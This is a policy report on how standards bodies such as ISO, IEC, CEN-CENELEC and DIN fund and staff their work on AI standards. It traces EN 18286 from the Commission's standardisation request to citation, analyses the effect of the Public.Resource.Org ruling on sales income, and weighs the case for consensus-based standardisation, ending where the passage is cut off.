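# Funding and capacity of standards bodies for AI safety and interoperability

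## What standards bodies do and how their documents gain legal force

A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements, test methods or formats for others to follow and check. Standards bodies, which develop and publish these documents, are mostly private. Volunteers write most of the text, usually on their employers' time. The bodies work by consensus. *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a guide from the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN), defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". This is weaker than unanimity, which the guide defines as the absence of negative votes.

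Artificial intelligence has brought these bodies two kinds of work. Companies need shared formats so that AI systems from different makers can exchange information (interoperability), and governments have written AI laws in general terms and left the detail to standards. The main example of such a law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which places its strictest product requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, trace the Act's duties through three levels. Legislators state an obligation broadly, standards and similar texts spell out what it implies for a technology, and engineers turn that into software requirements and tests. If the middle-level texts are late or vague, companies have to guess what the law requires.

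### Four kinds of standard

Management standards concern how an organisation runs itself. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out a management system for companies that develop or use AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities, risk reviews and internal audits. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets the standard. The certificate is evidence about the company's procedures and does not show that any particular model works well.

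Measurement standards describe how to test a property. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report and so less formal than a standard, covers the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well they maintain performance when conditions change. It lists metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls the report highly generic and gives examples showing that the right metric depends on the use. A filter that selects safe videos for children should favour precision, because letting a harmful video through is worse than blocking a harmless one. A shoplifting detector may favour recall, since the shop can tolerate false alarms if it catches most thieves.

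Product-safety standards set properties that a product must have before it goes on sale. The European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, the automatic recording of events that Article 12 of the AI Act requires of high-risk systems. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the draft as the counterpart of ISO/IEC 24970, an international logging standard that was nearing completion at the same time.

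Interoperability standards define the formats and rules that systems use to communicate. The Model Context Protocol, for example, lets a model connect to external tools and data through one common set of messages. It began as a specification that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024 without a formal standards body.

The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, in a reply about AI standards, that it had judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the quality management system required by Article 17 of the AI Act because the standard and the Act differ on the meaning of "risk" and the purpose of the system. Europe therefore had to write its own standard for that system.

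### The bodies and who may join them

| Body | Who takes part | AI work |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC, the main international bodies | One national member per country, which nominates experts | Joint subcommittee SC 42, home of ISO/IEC 42001 |
| CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies for general and electrical standards | National bodies of 34 countries | Joint committee JTC 21, which writes standards for the AI Act |
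| ETSI, the European telecommunications body | Companies, public authorities and research organisations, directly | Security of AI systems |
| ITU, a United Nations agency | States; companies and universities can join its technical work | AI in communications networks |
| IEEE, an engineers' association | Individuals and companies | Transparency and ethics of autonomous systems |
| IETF, which maintains internet protocols | Individuals, with no formal membership | Signals that tell AI crawlers how they may use content |
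| W3C, which maintains web standards | Paying organisations; its community groups are open to anyone | Early work on protocols for AI agents |
| Industry consortia, such as the Agentic AI Foundation | Mainly companies that pay to join | Shared protocols, including the Model Context Protocol |
| NIST, a US government agency | Its own staff, with public consultation | Voluntary risk framework, measurement research and, through its unit CAISI, model evaluation |

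Membership determines whom a company or campaigner has to persuade. Anyone with the time can argue in an IETF working group, but experts apply to join JTC 21 through their national standards body, according to the European Commission's public guidance on AI standards. Each country also has a "mirror committee" of stakeholders, which settles the national contribution. CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards* lists others who may observe the European committees, including industry associations and the four EU-funded groups that represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers. Observers can argue a case, but only the national bodies vote.

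International and European standards work overlaps a good deal. Under a 1991 agreement between CEN and ISO, CEN can adopt an ISO standard whole, or the two bodies can develop and approve one in parallel. CENELEC and IEC have a similar arrangement.

### One European standard from request to citation

EN 18286, the quality management standard that Europe wrote after turning down ISO/IEC 42001, has completed the whole process. It covers how a provider of high-risk AI organises design, testing, data management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

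The process began with a standardisation request, in which the Commission formally asks the European standards bodies to write standards that support a law. The Commission issued one for AI in 2023, before the Act was adopted, and a revised version in 2025. The request covers ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations and may refuse such a request. Their Technical Boards, on which the national members sit, vote on whether to accept it.

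Each standard then needs approval as a project. Under the internal regulations of CEN-CENELEC (2026), a national body, a technical committee, the Commission or a European trade or scientific association may propose a project. At least five national members must commit to taking part. For a joint committee such as JTC 21, CEN requires both Technical Boards to approve the project. Once it starts, national members must not publish conflicting standards of their own.

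JTC 21's Working Group 2 did the drafting. Small Business Standards, the EU-funded group for small firms, chairs the working group, and Denmark's national body runs JTC 21's secretariat. National bodies appoint the experts in a working group, but the experts serve in a personal capacity. The consumer group ANEC took part from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Commission officials attend as observers and advise on the law but do not draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI Act drafts and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together. When a draft is ready, the committee's chair judges whether it has consensus. If the committee cannot reach consensus, the national members can decide by majority and record the objections.

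The draft of EN 18286 went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18286*. An enquiry lasts twelve weeks, or sixteen if a member asks for an extension beforehand. Anyone may comment, and the national bodies vote at the same time.

The handling of comments is less visible. KAN (2020), a German commission that represents workplace-safety interests in standardisation, describes two rounds. First, people who objected explain their objections at a national meeting, and the mirror committee sends the agreed position to the European level. Experts there then go through the comments from all countries and accept or reject each change, by consensus where possible and otherwise by majority. The technical committee remains responsible for the outcome and may call a second enquiry, but not a third.

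The formal vote comes next, and for EN 18286 it closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). National bodies can approve, reject or abstain, but cannot attach conditions. CEN approves a standard if at least 55% of the votes cast are in favour and the countries in favour have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. For standards that the Commission has requested, CEN counts the votes twice, once for all members and once for a class it calls "Blue-type" members. If the results differ, the Blue-type result decides. CEN's *Voting policy* attributes this to an EU regulation of 2022, which gave national standards bodies the decisive say over requested standards.

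After a positive vote, the technical content can barely change, and any remaining technical comments are deferred to the next revision. National bodies must publish the identical text and withdraw conflicting standards, normally within six months. Britain's national body issued its edition on 23 July 2026, and the German edition is dated September.

Legal effect still depended on the Commission, which checks whether a finished standard meets the request and reflects the law. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. According to Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, EN 18286 gained legal effect on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) had already described the standard in July as "providing presumption of conformity", almost three months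 before the standard had that effect.

### How a voluntary document comes to bind

Presumption of conformity is the strongest legal effect a standard can have under the AI Act. Article 40 grants it to high-risk systems that follow a harmonised standard, which is one written in response to a standardisation request, once the standard has been cited in the Official Journal. A market authority that doubts such a system must then show that it falls short, whereas without the presumption the provider must show that it complies. The law firm CMS stresses that the presumption is rebuttable and is not automatic approval, so authorities can still question a system's compliance.

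The presumption of conformity extends only to the legal requirements that the cited standard covers, and an annex to each standard maps its clauses to the articles of the law. EN 18286 addresses Article 17, so a provider that follows it must still show by other means that its system is accurate, robust and secure. Providers may also prove compliance without using harmonised standards, but doing so carries more legal risk and probably costs more, so companies treat these voluntary standards as close to compulsory.

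Since 1985, the EU has regulated products by having legislators set "essential requirements" and private bodies supply the technical detail. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held, in the *James Elliott Construction* case, that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must closely monitor how they are drafted. The Commission accepts that duty but says it has no power to interfere with technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements. Its main means of control is refusing to cite a standard. Once a standard is cited, member states and the European Parliament can object formally, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation. Where standards are missing or inadequate, the AI Act lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications.

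American state laws refer to standards much more loosely. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework describing how they approach incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". It does not make any named standard compulsory. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, likewise relies on a published framework. Neither law gives companies a presumption of compliance for following a particular standard. Texas comes closer. Its 2025 AI law gives a defence to a company that finds a violation through internal review, provided that it substantially follows NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk framework.

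Standards can also bind companies without a statute. If a hospital's contract for diagnostic software requires conformity with ISO/IEC 42001, the supplier is legally obliged to conform. Government contracts have the same effect on a larger scale, because suppliers that want them will often change the product they sell to everyone. An insurer can ask for a certificate before it offers cover. In a negligence case, a court may treat a widely used standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

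The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires member governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A regulation that follows such a standard is presumed, subject to rebuttal, to create no unnecessary obstacle to trade. These rules give ISO and IEC standards weight even in countries that had little part in writing them. The Commission also says it prefers international standards, though its decision on ISO/IEC 42001 suggests it sets that preference aside when a standard does not fit the law.

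### The four parts of capacity

A standards body's capacity to do this work well and on time depends on its money, expert time, technical knowledge and procedures.

Standards bodies get their money mainly from fees, grants and sales of their documents, and it pays for secretariats, editing, meetings and translation. They also need qualified people with time to draft standards and read hundreds of comments. National bodies as well as working groups can run short of this expert time. CEN expects a member to abstain when its country has no expertise or interest in a draft, so a country without AI specialists will seldom use its vote.

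Standards committees need technical knowledge as well as staff. A grant can pay for experts' time, but it cannot by itself produce a reliable test that researchers have yet to devise. In its regulation on standardisation, the European Union (2012) asked legislators to define essential requirements precisely so that standards bodies would not misread them. Article 15 of the AI Act sets general objectives for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. As Tamponi and colleagues point out, it contains no metrics or acceptability thresholds, and the Act itself acknowledges that measurement methods are still lacking. The Commission's checklist for citation nevertheless calls for tests that others can reproduce.

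Procedure covers the rules on who may take part, how long each stage lasts and what counts as agreement. EN 18286 needed about fifty weeks from the start of its enquiry to citation, and the enquiry and formal vote normally take twenty of those weeks. CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process* cuts the formal vote from eight weeks to four, starting in the last quarter of 2026. From early 2027, a draft that passes its enquiry will go straight to publication unless the committee has made technical changes in response to the comments.

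## Who pays for standards work

Standards bodies raise money by selling their documents, charging members, certifying products and companies, and applying for public grants. The mix varies widely between bodies and largely explains which of them object to giving standards away. Their accounts omit the working time of the experts who write the documents, which is almost certainly the largest contribution.

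### What the accounts show

ISO took in CHF 49.9 million in 2024, according to ISO's *Shaping the future through standards*. Its national members paid CHF 22.6 million of that in fees. They also sell ISO standards in their own countries, and paid ISO CHF 14.9 million in royalties on those sales. ISO's own sales added a net CHF 7.0 million. The remaining CHF 5.3 million was earmarked for capacity-building and for ISO's strategy. ISO ended the year with an operating surplus of CHF 40,000.

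IEC depends slightly more on sales. Its income in 2025 was CHF 36.1 million, including CHF 17.2 million from sales and royalties and CHF 13.2 million from membership dues (IEC, 2026). Another CHF 5.2 million came from operating its certification systems, which let a manufacturer test a product once and use the result in many countries. Income from these systems has grown by 62% since 2021.

The sales figure is the amount IEC keeps after paying national members their share. IEC took in about CHF 29 million from its own shop, resellers and national members, and paid CHF 11.8 million of it back to the national members. A fall in sales would therefore reduce income for national bodies as well as for IEC's Geneva office.

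DIN, Germany's national standards body, reports that its own earnings made up 61.3% of its income in 2024, project funding from industry 17.4% and public project funding 11.9%, which leaves about 9% for membership fees. Most of its own earnings come from selling standards, other publications and services, but an older DIN breakdown also includes interest and rent, so 61.3% is an upper limit on what DIN earns from standards. DIN's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), again ranks commercial activity first among its income sources for 2025, with public grants ahead of membership fees.

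| Body and year | Sales and royalties | Membership fees | Certification | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO, 2024 | 44% | 45% | None | 11%, earmarked funds |
| IEC, 2025 | 48% | 37% | 14% | 1% |
| DIN, 2024 | At most 61% | About 9% | Not shown separately | 29%, project funding from industry and government |

Britain's BSI has a large commercial business alongside its standards work. Its *Annual Report & Accounts 2025* divides the group's services into "Knowledge Solutions", which develops and distributes standards and sells related advice, and "Assurance Services", which includes certification. Such a group can earn little from a standard itself and still profit from audits against it. It also has a commercial interest in standards that organisations can be certified against, such as ISO/IEC 42001.

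CEN and CENELEC leave the sale of standards to their national members. The European Commission explained in its reply to the Ombudsman that experts assign the two organisations the right to exploit their contributions, for the benefit of those members. The joint office in Brussels relies on grants and on financial contributions from members.

ETSI, the IETF and W3C publish their standards free of charge and rely on other income. ETSI's members pay contributions that rise with their turnover. W3C's membership fees depend on the member's revenue and country. The IETF depends on meeting fees, sponsors and the Internet Society, a non-profit that earns much of its income from the .org domain registry. IEEE sells most of its standards but gives away a set on AI ethics and governance. NIST can publish for free because the US federal government funds its work.

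### The working time that no accounts record

Employers pay most of the people who draft standards, and no standards body records that cost in its accounts. The amount is uncertain, but it must be large, judging by the bodies' own headcounts. IEC counts about 30,000 experts and has staff equal to 147 full-time posts. At 220 working days per post, the staff work about 32,000 days a year. The experts together work more than that if each contributes just over one day a year.

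IEC spent a total of CHF 39.5 million in 2025, or about CHF 1,300 for each expert. If a day of an engineer's time costs an employer CHF 800 (an assumption, and probably a low one for Switzerland), less than two days of work per expert would cost employers as much as IEC spent on staff, offices, software and meetings. An active member of a working group can spend two days on a single round of comments.

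DIN reports about 37,500 outside experts and 590 employees, so the experts contribute more total working time than the staff if each gives more than about three and a half days a year. Some listed experts are surely inactive, but a very high share would have to be inactive for the staff to contribute more.

A standards body has little control over the time of the engineers who write its standards. If a company moves its engineer to a product launch, the working group loses an author, though the secretariat's budget stays the same. The body can't easily hire a replacement because its income is meant to cover meetings and editing, not authors' salaries. Some employers pay an engineer to help write a standard and then pay again for copies of it.

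### What the European Union pays

The EU and the EFTA countries (Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland) help pay for the Brussels office of CEN and CENELEC through an operating grant. In its report to the Commission for 2025, CEN puts the grant at €2.43 million, €2.30 million of it from the EU. The parties signed the grant on 30 April, four months into the year it covered. The framework agreement behind earlier grants had expired at the end of 2024, and they had not signed a new one.

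CEN and CENELEC also received commitments of €5.83 million in action grants, which pay for particular tasks such as drafting or translating a standard. About €4.2 million of this was for national bodies and consultants. These sums cover every field the two organisations work in, from cement to toys.

It is hard to establish how much of the money supports AI standards. The European Commission says in its public guidance that CEN-CENELEC has received several grants to develop standards for the AI Act, but gives no amounts. Such grants can support secretariats or pay for subcontracted experts where a committee lacks knowledge or has too narrow a membership. CEN's report does not list AI funding separately either. It shows that CEN accepted thirteen standardisation requests in 2025, including the revised one on AI, and that only one of the year's sixteen grant contracts was for work under a standardisation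 request. That contract was one of nine worth €3.14 million in total, so any new grant in 2025 for drafting under the AI request must have been smaller than €3.14 million. Grants from earlier years would be additional.

The EU gives separate grants to the four "Annex III organisations" that observe the European committees. The Commission told the Ombudsman that these grants average €1.37 million a year for the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental group ECOS, €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC and €1.65 million for Small Business Standards (SBS). The total is about €4.2 million a year, again for all fields. The Commission says the funding offsets most of the four groups' participation costs and that it grew between 2015 and 2023.

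Each group follows many committees, so it has less money for each one than the totals suggest. CEN's report lists the technical bodies that each group could access, and took part in when relevant, during 2025.

| Organisation | Average yearly EU grant | Technical bodies, 2025 | Grant per body |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC | €1.37 million | 215 | €6,400 |
| ECOS | €833,000 | 236 | €3,500 |
| ETUC | €366,000 | 58 | €6,300 |
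| SBS | €1.65 million | 212 | €7,800 |

These quotients are too high, because the grants also pay for policy work and publicity, and the counts leave out bodies that belong only to CENELEC or ETSI. However, the groups do not follow every committee equally closely. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, whereas ECOS mostly monitors the AI work from a distance.

Individual European experts can apply for fellowships from StandICT, an EU-funded programme that supports their work on international standards. It has paid over €7 million to more than 900 experts, an average of about €7,800 each. According to the Commission's guidance, the next call will focus on AI and harmonised standards.

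### The cost of one expert for two years

To see what €7,800 can buy, suppose an organisation keeps one expert in one AI working group for two years. The hours, hourly costs, fares and fees are round-number assumptions, not survey figures. The middle case assumes five hours a week for online meetings, reading, drafting and the national mirror committee, at €75 an hour including overheads. It adds two trips a year at €1,200 each and a yearly fee of €1,000 to the national standards body. National bodies' fees vary, and the low case assumes no fee, no travel and half the hours at €50 each. The high case assumes ten hours a week at €100 each, four trips a year at €1,500 each and a yearly fee of €2,000.

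| Cost over two years | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | €13,000 | €39,000 | €104,000 |
| Travel | €0 | €4,800 | €12,000 |
| Fees | €0 | €2,000 | €4,000 |
| Total | €13,000 | €45,800 | €120,000 |
| Share that an average fellowship would cover | 60% | 17% | 6% |

In the middle case, the fellowship covers travel and fees and leaves about €1,000 for time, which pays for 13 of the expert's 520 hours. A large company can absorb the other 507 in an existing salary, but a self-employed specialist loses income for those hours, and for a charity they are a large part of a post. The comparison is slightly unfair to StandICT, since many fellowships may support tasks shorter than two years of committee work. It still suggests that fellowships of this size mainly help people whose employers already cover their time.

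Two years is also shorter than the 32.9 months that IEC standards took to develop on average in 2025. Following one project for that long would cost about €63,000 on the middle assumptions, and an organisation that wants an expert in several working groups would have to multiply that figure by the number of groups.

The British government similarly pays for travel, accommodation and related expenses for BSI's network of about 50 consumer representatives, along with training and research. According to CEN's report, Bulgaria's national standards body spent 2025 inviting the country's best-known consumer organisation to take part, but the organisation declined because it could not afford to.

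EU grants are too small to replace employers as the main funders. The operating grant, the action grants and the average payments to the four Annex III organisations add up to about €12.5 million a year. If all of it went to experts at the middle-case cost of €22,900 a year, it would fund roughly 545 places in working groups. Germany's national body alone has almost seventy times as many experts. Public money could more realistically fill particular gaps, for example by paying a few specialists in model testing or funding a permanent post at a consumer group.

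### The Public.Resource.Org ruling

An EU court ruling has created a legal problem for the standards bodies that depend on sales. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the need to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice set aside that judgment and annulled the Commission's decision.

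The Court relied on its finding in *James Elliott Construction* that harmonised standards form part of EU law. People need to be able to read the law that applies to them, so an overriding public interest required the Commission to disclose the four standards. Fortuna's Euronews article *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies' funding* quotes Michael Veale of University College London as saying that a full set of the standards a law refers to can cost hundreds of euros.

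The judgment is narrower than some accounts suggest. It requires the Commission to release a harmonised standard when someone requests it under the EU's rules on access to documents, but it does not order national bodies to stop selling standards or to put them online. The applicants had also argued that copyright cannot protect these standards at all, which the Court found no need to decide. CEN and CENELEC stress in their response that harmonised standards remain under copyright, which may limit what people can do with a copy they receive.

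The Commission also reads the ruling as covering only standards it has cited in the Official Journal, since a standard has no legal effect before then. On this reading, the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission argued that it must refuse to disclose preparatory papers because disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. The sales model is therefore one of the legal grounds for keeping AI drafts closed.

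The Commission and the national bodies give access to standards through online reading portals. By March 2025 the Commission had received about 350 requests covering some 500 eligible standards, according to slides it showed to member states. These numbers are small compared with the 15,210 publications that IEC's web shop alone sold in 2024.

The judgment requires only disclosure on request, but the head of the Commission's standards policy unit has since described the principle more broadly. At a hearing in March 2026, the official said that under the Court's case law standards should be "public, free, and accessible", according to a summary by the EESC (2026), the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society groups. A 2026 plan for free online repositories would go further than the reading portals.

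ISO and IEC took the dispute back to court in late 2024, when they sued the Commission in the General Court over its decision to disclose European standards that reproduce international ones. Many European standards do so word for word, so a duty to disclose the European text also covers the text of a document that ISO or IEC sells worldwide. IEC's performance report of March 2026 does not mention a ruling in the case, and its list of risks still begins with "Disruption of the current business model if Standards become free of charge".

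### The argument over free access

The case for charging is that secretariats, editing and translation cost money, and that buyers can fairly be asked to pay because they benefit from the standard. Sales also give a body some independence from governments and its largest members. Olia Kanevskaia of Utrecht University told Euronews that the ruling was likely to affect the funding of CEN and CENELEC for this reason. The applicants' lawyers agreed and welcomed the consequences, predicting "a full reset" of the European system.

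Critics reply that ETSI, the IETF and W3C give their standards away and are still operating. ETSI is the strongest example because it is one of the three bodies that the EU recognises for harmonised standards, which shows that free publication is compatible with that legal role. Critics can also argue that volunteers write the text, and that a small firm should not have to buy a document to learn how to comply with a law.

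ETSI's example does not transfer easily, though. Its members include large telecommunications companies that earn a great deal when their equipment works together, so they have good reason to pay for the standards directly. Companies that follow a standard on toy safety or on human oversight of AI have less to gain from paying for everyone else's copy. If CEN's national members gave up sales income and raised participation fees to make up for it, small firms would pay less to read standards but more to help write them. A public grant would avoid this, but governments would have to keep paying it, and the late signature of the 2025 operating grant suggests that standards bodies have some reason to worry about relying on one.

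Veale wrote that the ruling left the Commission free to pay for the creation of standards, license them from the standards bodies or publish them proactively. He also pointed out that free access to a finished text does not address the question of who wrote it, which he considered the larger problem for the AI Act.

### How much income is exposed

The ruling threatens only the part of a body's income that comes from standards cited in EU law, and only to the extent that buyers stop paying. The loss can be written as

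share of income lost = S × C × L

where S is the share of income from selling standards, C is the share of those sales that comes from cited standards, and L is the fraction of those sales that free access displaces.

An estimate of C comes from a 2021 study by the consultancy EY for the Commission. BusinessEurope (2024), a federation of European employers, reports the study's finding that cited standards make up 30% of European standards but bring in 50% of sales. On average, then, a cited standard earns about 2.3 times as much as an uncited one.

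| Body | Income from sales (S) | Lost if all sales of cited standards end (C = 50%, L = 100%) | Lost if a quarter of them end (L = 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIN | At most 61% | At most 31% | At most 8% |
| IEC | 48% | 24% | 6% |
| ISO | 44% | 22% | 5.5% |

All three rows probably overstate the danger. DIN's earnings include services and rent. ISO and IEC sell all over the world, and many of their standards have no role in EU law, so for them C should be well below 50%. L is also unlikely to reach 100% while free access means reading a document on a portal. Companies often need copies they can search, annotate and share, and they buy subscriptions that cover much more than cited standards. A ruling that removed copyright altogether would be a greater threat to the bodies, because resellers could then compete with them.

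Sales and royalties have not collapsed since the ruling. ISO's royalties from members were almost unchanged in 2024, and its own sales rose by 6%. IEC's sales and royalties dipped slightly in 2024, then grew by 7.5% in 2025 to their highest level in five years. These figures are weak evidence about the long run, since few people have used the portals so far and subscription contracts may delay any effect. But they count against the claim that disclosure on request does immediate damage.

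IEC is short of money for a different reason. Its operating income rose by 17% between 2021 and 2025 while its spending rose by 43%, and it has run an operating deficit in each of the past three years. Its chief executive attributes the record spending mainly to investment in IT and digital products. IEC also reports new revenue measures and a funding reform. The deficit was CHF 3.4 million in 2025, and reserves have fallen from CHF 49.2 million to CHF 39.7 million in four years. If IEC also lost half its sales income, the annual deficit would grow to about CHF 12 million and the reserves would last a little over three years.

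Standards for the AI Act are more exposed than average. The Commission requested them in order to cite them, so if the process works, all of them will be cited (C is 100%). They are too few to matter much to a national body with thousands of titles. But because anyone will be able to read them free, a standards body has less commercial reason to assign editors and project managers to them, which strengthens the case for action grants tied to these standards.

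If membership fees had to replace sales revenue entirely, ISO would need to raise its fees by 97% and IEC by 130%. National bodies would pay those increases first and would then have to recover the money from governments, their own members or the experts' employers.

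## The case for leaving AI standards to consensus bodies

Employers supply most of the working time that goes into standards, and most of their associations want the existing bodies to stay in charge, as do CEN, CENELEC and their national members. They all accept that standards take too long, but they would rather give the bodies more experts and better instructions than move the work elsewhere. *From delay to delivery* (2025), by Orgalim, the federation of Europe's technology industries, describes this as upgrading the system instead of replacing it.

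Some of these groups at first opposed any large reform of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU law that governs the system. BusinessEurope (2023) considered a revision unnecessary. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, saw "neither need nor merit" in a revision beyond a targeted amendment (*The Regulation 1025/2012 is a Strong Base for European Standardisation*). By December 2025 BusinessEurope was asking for changes, though mostly to the Commission's part of the process.

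### Knowledge held by firms

The engineers who run high-risk AI systems are well placed to decide which events those systems must log, because they know which records help trace faults, how much storage the records take up and which of them expose personal data. A ministry could hire a few of these engineers, but hardly enough for every topic and sector. In their *Joint statement on the Commission's proposal on Common Specifications* (2025), industry associations argue that CEN, CENELEC and ETSI already have the necessary expertise, and that any public alternative would have to duplicate it. In their response to the Commission's Single Market Strategy of May 2025, CEN and CENELEC put their network at more than 200,000 experts.

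Official estimates also suggest that industry pays most of the cost. BusinessEurope (2025) quotes an EU impact assessment that put industry's share at 93–95%, and a 2021 study for the Commission that put the EU's contribution at 0.53%.

However, the 200,000 experts cover every field, not just AI, and BusinessEurope itself says that Europe lacks standardisation experts. Amirifar and Collot, who work for CEN-CENELEC, acknowledge in *Bridging legislation and innovation* that some AI topics, such as trustworthiness, still lack maturity or scientific consensus, so firms can't yet supply the knowledge needed to standardise them.

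Firms also have an interest in what the standard requires, and how much that matters depends on who is harmed by a failure. If two companies' AI agents cannot exchange messages, both companies lose business, so their engineers have reason to write a format that works. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects older applicants, the applicants bear the loss and may never find out. If a committee has to set the largest acceptable gap in error rates between age groups, the vendors know best what is achievable, but each has a reason to propose a gap that its current product meets. A large firm may instead favour demanding rules, such as costly paperwork that its smaller rivals can't afford. At the March 2026 hearing that the EESC summarised, an adviser to the trade union confederation ETUC said that standards had historically been "by and for businesses", not for social or ethical needs.

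Supporters of the system can reply that firms do not all want the same thing. Banks and hospitals suffer when the AI systems they buy fail, so they have reason to press vendors for stricter tests. The Commission can also refuse to cite a weak standard, and it turns many down. BusinessEurope, citing a Commission evaluation, reports that the Commission's consultants gave negative assessments to 68.7% of standards between 2018 and 2022. Of the 4,942 standards that the European bodies offered between 2013 and 2024, the Commission had cited 3,272, or 66%. Firms therefore cannot write whatever rules they like, but the same figures weaken the claim that industry's experts reliably produce what the law needs. The consultants objected on both formal and substantive grounds, so the number of drafts that were too lenient cannot be determined from these totals.

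### Whether a rule works in practice

People who have to apply a rule are well placed to notice if it won't work. If a draft standard required a person to review every decision of a high-risk system, an engineer at a bank with 10,000 credit applications a day would point out that reviewers would have only seconds for each one and would soon approve everything.

BusinessEurope contrasts this kind of scrutiny with the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which took about nine months. Roughly 1,000 stakeholders took part, but they had 13 days to comment on the first draft, 27 days over the winter holidays for the second and 19 days for the third. A single enquiry on a European standard lasts at least twelve weeks. BusinessEurope calls the outcome a failure, but its evidence is about the consultation. It names no requirement in the code that proved unworkable,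 and it conceded that the code had not yet been tested through enforcement.

Developers can judge whether a rule is affordable and technically feasible, but they are less able to judge whether it prevents the harm, and the people affected may know more about that. A log format can be cheap to implement and still leave out what a rejected applicant would need to contest the decision. CEN and CENELEC answer that such people can take part. JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness, which according to Amirifar and Collot publishes a free newsletter with ETUC's support. Groups such as ETUC can use their observer seats to raise the applicant's problem, but they have no vote.

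### Consensus and adoption

Companies follow most standards only because they find them useful, so consensus does a lot to encourage adoption. Engineers who have argued over a text for two years understand it, and their employers may have started building products to meet it before it is published. Even a company whose objection was rejected has received an answer to it.

The AI Act weakens this part of the case. A provider of high-risk AI has to comply with the Act, and following a standard cited by the Commission is the safest way to do so, whatever the provider thinks of the drafting. In BusinessEurope's case study on fire alarms, CEN produced new standards for multi-sensor detectors around 2014 and 2015, but the Commission never cited them. Manufacturers can't base the legally required declaration of performance on an uncited standard, and BusinessEurope says this makes them hesitant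 to adopt new technology. Its complaint is about slow citation, but the case study also shows that consensus among experts did not bring adoption without the Commission's approval.

Construction law is an extreme case because it makes harmonised standards compulsory in practice, whereas the AI Act lets providers prove compliance in other ways. Supporters of consensus bodies can therefore fairly reply that an AI standard engineers consider unworkable could lose users, even though the law is binding. Engineers' acceptance of a standard may also affect how companies comply, for example whether they change the system or only produce more documents. It is too early to measure either effect because EN 18286 has had legal force only since October 2026.

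Legal duties also change the incentives of firms on a standards committee. Firms want a shared message format, so they have little reason to block agreement on one. But a firm that dislikes a legal duty may gain from delaying the standards that support it if legislators postpone the duty until the standards are ready. If the law applies on schedule, the firm has to guess what compliance requires, so industry has reasons both to stall and to finish the standards.

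### International alignment

Companies that sell in many countries would rather meet one standard than a different one in each. The *Joint statement on the Commission's proposal on Common Specifications* warns that technical rules written by the Commission would draw Europe away from ISO, IEC and ITU and create a barrier to trade. BusinessEurope wants Europe to uphold the "primacy of international standards" and gives an example from lighting. In 2022 Saudi Arabia began to require the 2020 version of an IEC standard, but the EU did not approve its own version until 2023. The gap of about a year and a half caused manufacturers problems with approvals, certification and launch dates.

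In the lighting dispute, both sides wanted much the same standard but disagreed about timing. On AI, the EU and the international bodies have sometimes wanted different standards. Automatically preferring the international text would have given providers ISO/IEC 42001, which did not fit their legal duty. Amirifar and Collot describe a more modest policy, under which JTC 21 can adopt SC 42's work where it considers this relevant and otherwise tries to keep divergence small. This seems sensible for vocabulary, logging formats and many test methods, which can be the same across legal systems. It is harder to apply to decisions about how much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable, because countries disagree. World Trade Organization rules leave room for such differences.

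Copyright is another obstacle to reuse. BusinessEurope says the Public.Resource.Org ruling has jeopardised the relationship between the international bodies and the European system.

### Independence from government

Supporters also worry that officials who control a technical text could change it to please a minister or help in a trade dispute, which would give engineers and foreign companies less reason to trust it. BusinessEurope fears that even a regular review of the official status of CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would give the Commission more leverage over these private organisations. It says they already accept some requests because they feel unable to refuse.

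A committee that is independent of government is still subject to the interests of its experts' employers. Engineers also have no special authority over political questions, and BusinessEurope comes close to conceding this. It complains that the AI Act left technical committees to make "legislative decisions", and it wants legislators to write clearer requirements. When requirements are clear, the division of labour is easy to defend, because legislators decide how much risk is acceptable and experts work out how to measure it. But where the Act sets no thresholds, as with accuracy and robustness, the committee must either set them itself, which is partly a political choice, or leave them to each provider.

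BusinessEurope also wants standards for services to exclude the management of staff, which it regards as a matter for employers and unions to settle.

### What they ask of the Commission

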